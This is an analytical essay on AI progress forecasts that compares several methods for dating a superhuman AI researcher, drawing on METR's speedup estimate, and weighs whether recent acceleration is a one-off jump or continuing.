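The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The group defines that arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

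The group started from METR's figures. Progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, which implies that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 was below 4% under even the group's most aggressive model. The group then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives | What has to hold |
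|---|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues |
| Extend staff reports of their productivity | mid-2028 | The reports are accurate and growth stays exponential |
| Extend Anthropic's data on automated tasks | late 2027 | The company's measure captures the hardest work |
| Extend the rise in productivity gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more than the one before |
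| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's estimate and the model are both right |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent, because most rely on METR's redacted judgement or on figures from Anthropic's staff. The first four could be too cautious because they leave out the further speedup that automation would bring, but they also assume that trends in measurable work extend to research judgement. If Tadepalli is right that AI deserves 44% of the credit, the speedup from AI is about 1.4 times rather than 1.7.

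The earliest date is also the least reliable. It comes from a model under which the present situation was very unlikely, and Lifland and colleagues could not determine why the model had been wrong. When they also required it to match a 1.2x speedup in May 2026, its predictions moved later.

### How a single speedup would differ from continuing acceleration

METR's assessment compares average progress in two periods, so it can't show whether the pace is still rising. Suppose a company's models used to gain 5 index points every six months. The table shows three ways they could gain 20 points in the next year, double the earlier pace, and what would follow from each.

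| Pattern | Points gained in each of the next four half-years | Total in second year |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary boost | 10, 10, 5, 5 | 10 |
| Single lasting speedup | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 20 |
| Continuing acceleration | 8, 12, 18, 27 | 45 |

On a graph of scores over time, a single speedup makes the line steeper once, while continuing acceleration keeps making it steeper. After one year, the only difference is that a single speedup has produced gains of 10 and then 10 points, and continuing acceleration has produced gains of 8 and then 12. METR's 95% interval for the whole period runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace, so a difference this small would be hard to detect. The second year would make it much clearer.

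There are good reasons to expect a temporary boost. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that the model's jump in capability might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute, after which progress would slow again. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone are still consistent with a single jump at Mythos and little change in pace otherwise. He argues that Anthropic's internal models rule this out, because including newer ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

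Reinforcement learning could also have provided a temporary boost. Companies quickly raised its share of training compute from a low level, which they can't keep doing once the share is large. *METR Time Horizons* made this argument early in 2026, when time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, which doesn't by itself show whether the pace had begun to slow.

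Growth in industry-wide totals can speed up even when no company's growth does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration happened because Anthropic, whose revenue was growing about tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total. The effect ends once Anthropic makes up most of the total. METR's main estimate avoids this problem because it covers only Anthropic's models.

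Faster progress makes research harder sooner, so AI has to make researchers more and more productive just to keep progress at twice its old pace. If AI's boost to researchers' productivity stayed at tenfold, progress would gradually slow.

Staff reports suggest the productivity gain is still growing, from about 4 times in March to about 12 times in the autumn. If Anthropic's models gained six ECI points over those months, roughly their average pace since early 2025, each point made labour about 20% more productive. That is above the 15% needed for a self-sustaining loop if labour is the only input to research. If experiments matter as much as labour, each point raised research effort by only about 10%, which is too little. If the models gained ten points, the figures would be about 12% and 6%, both too low.
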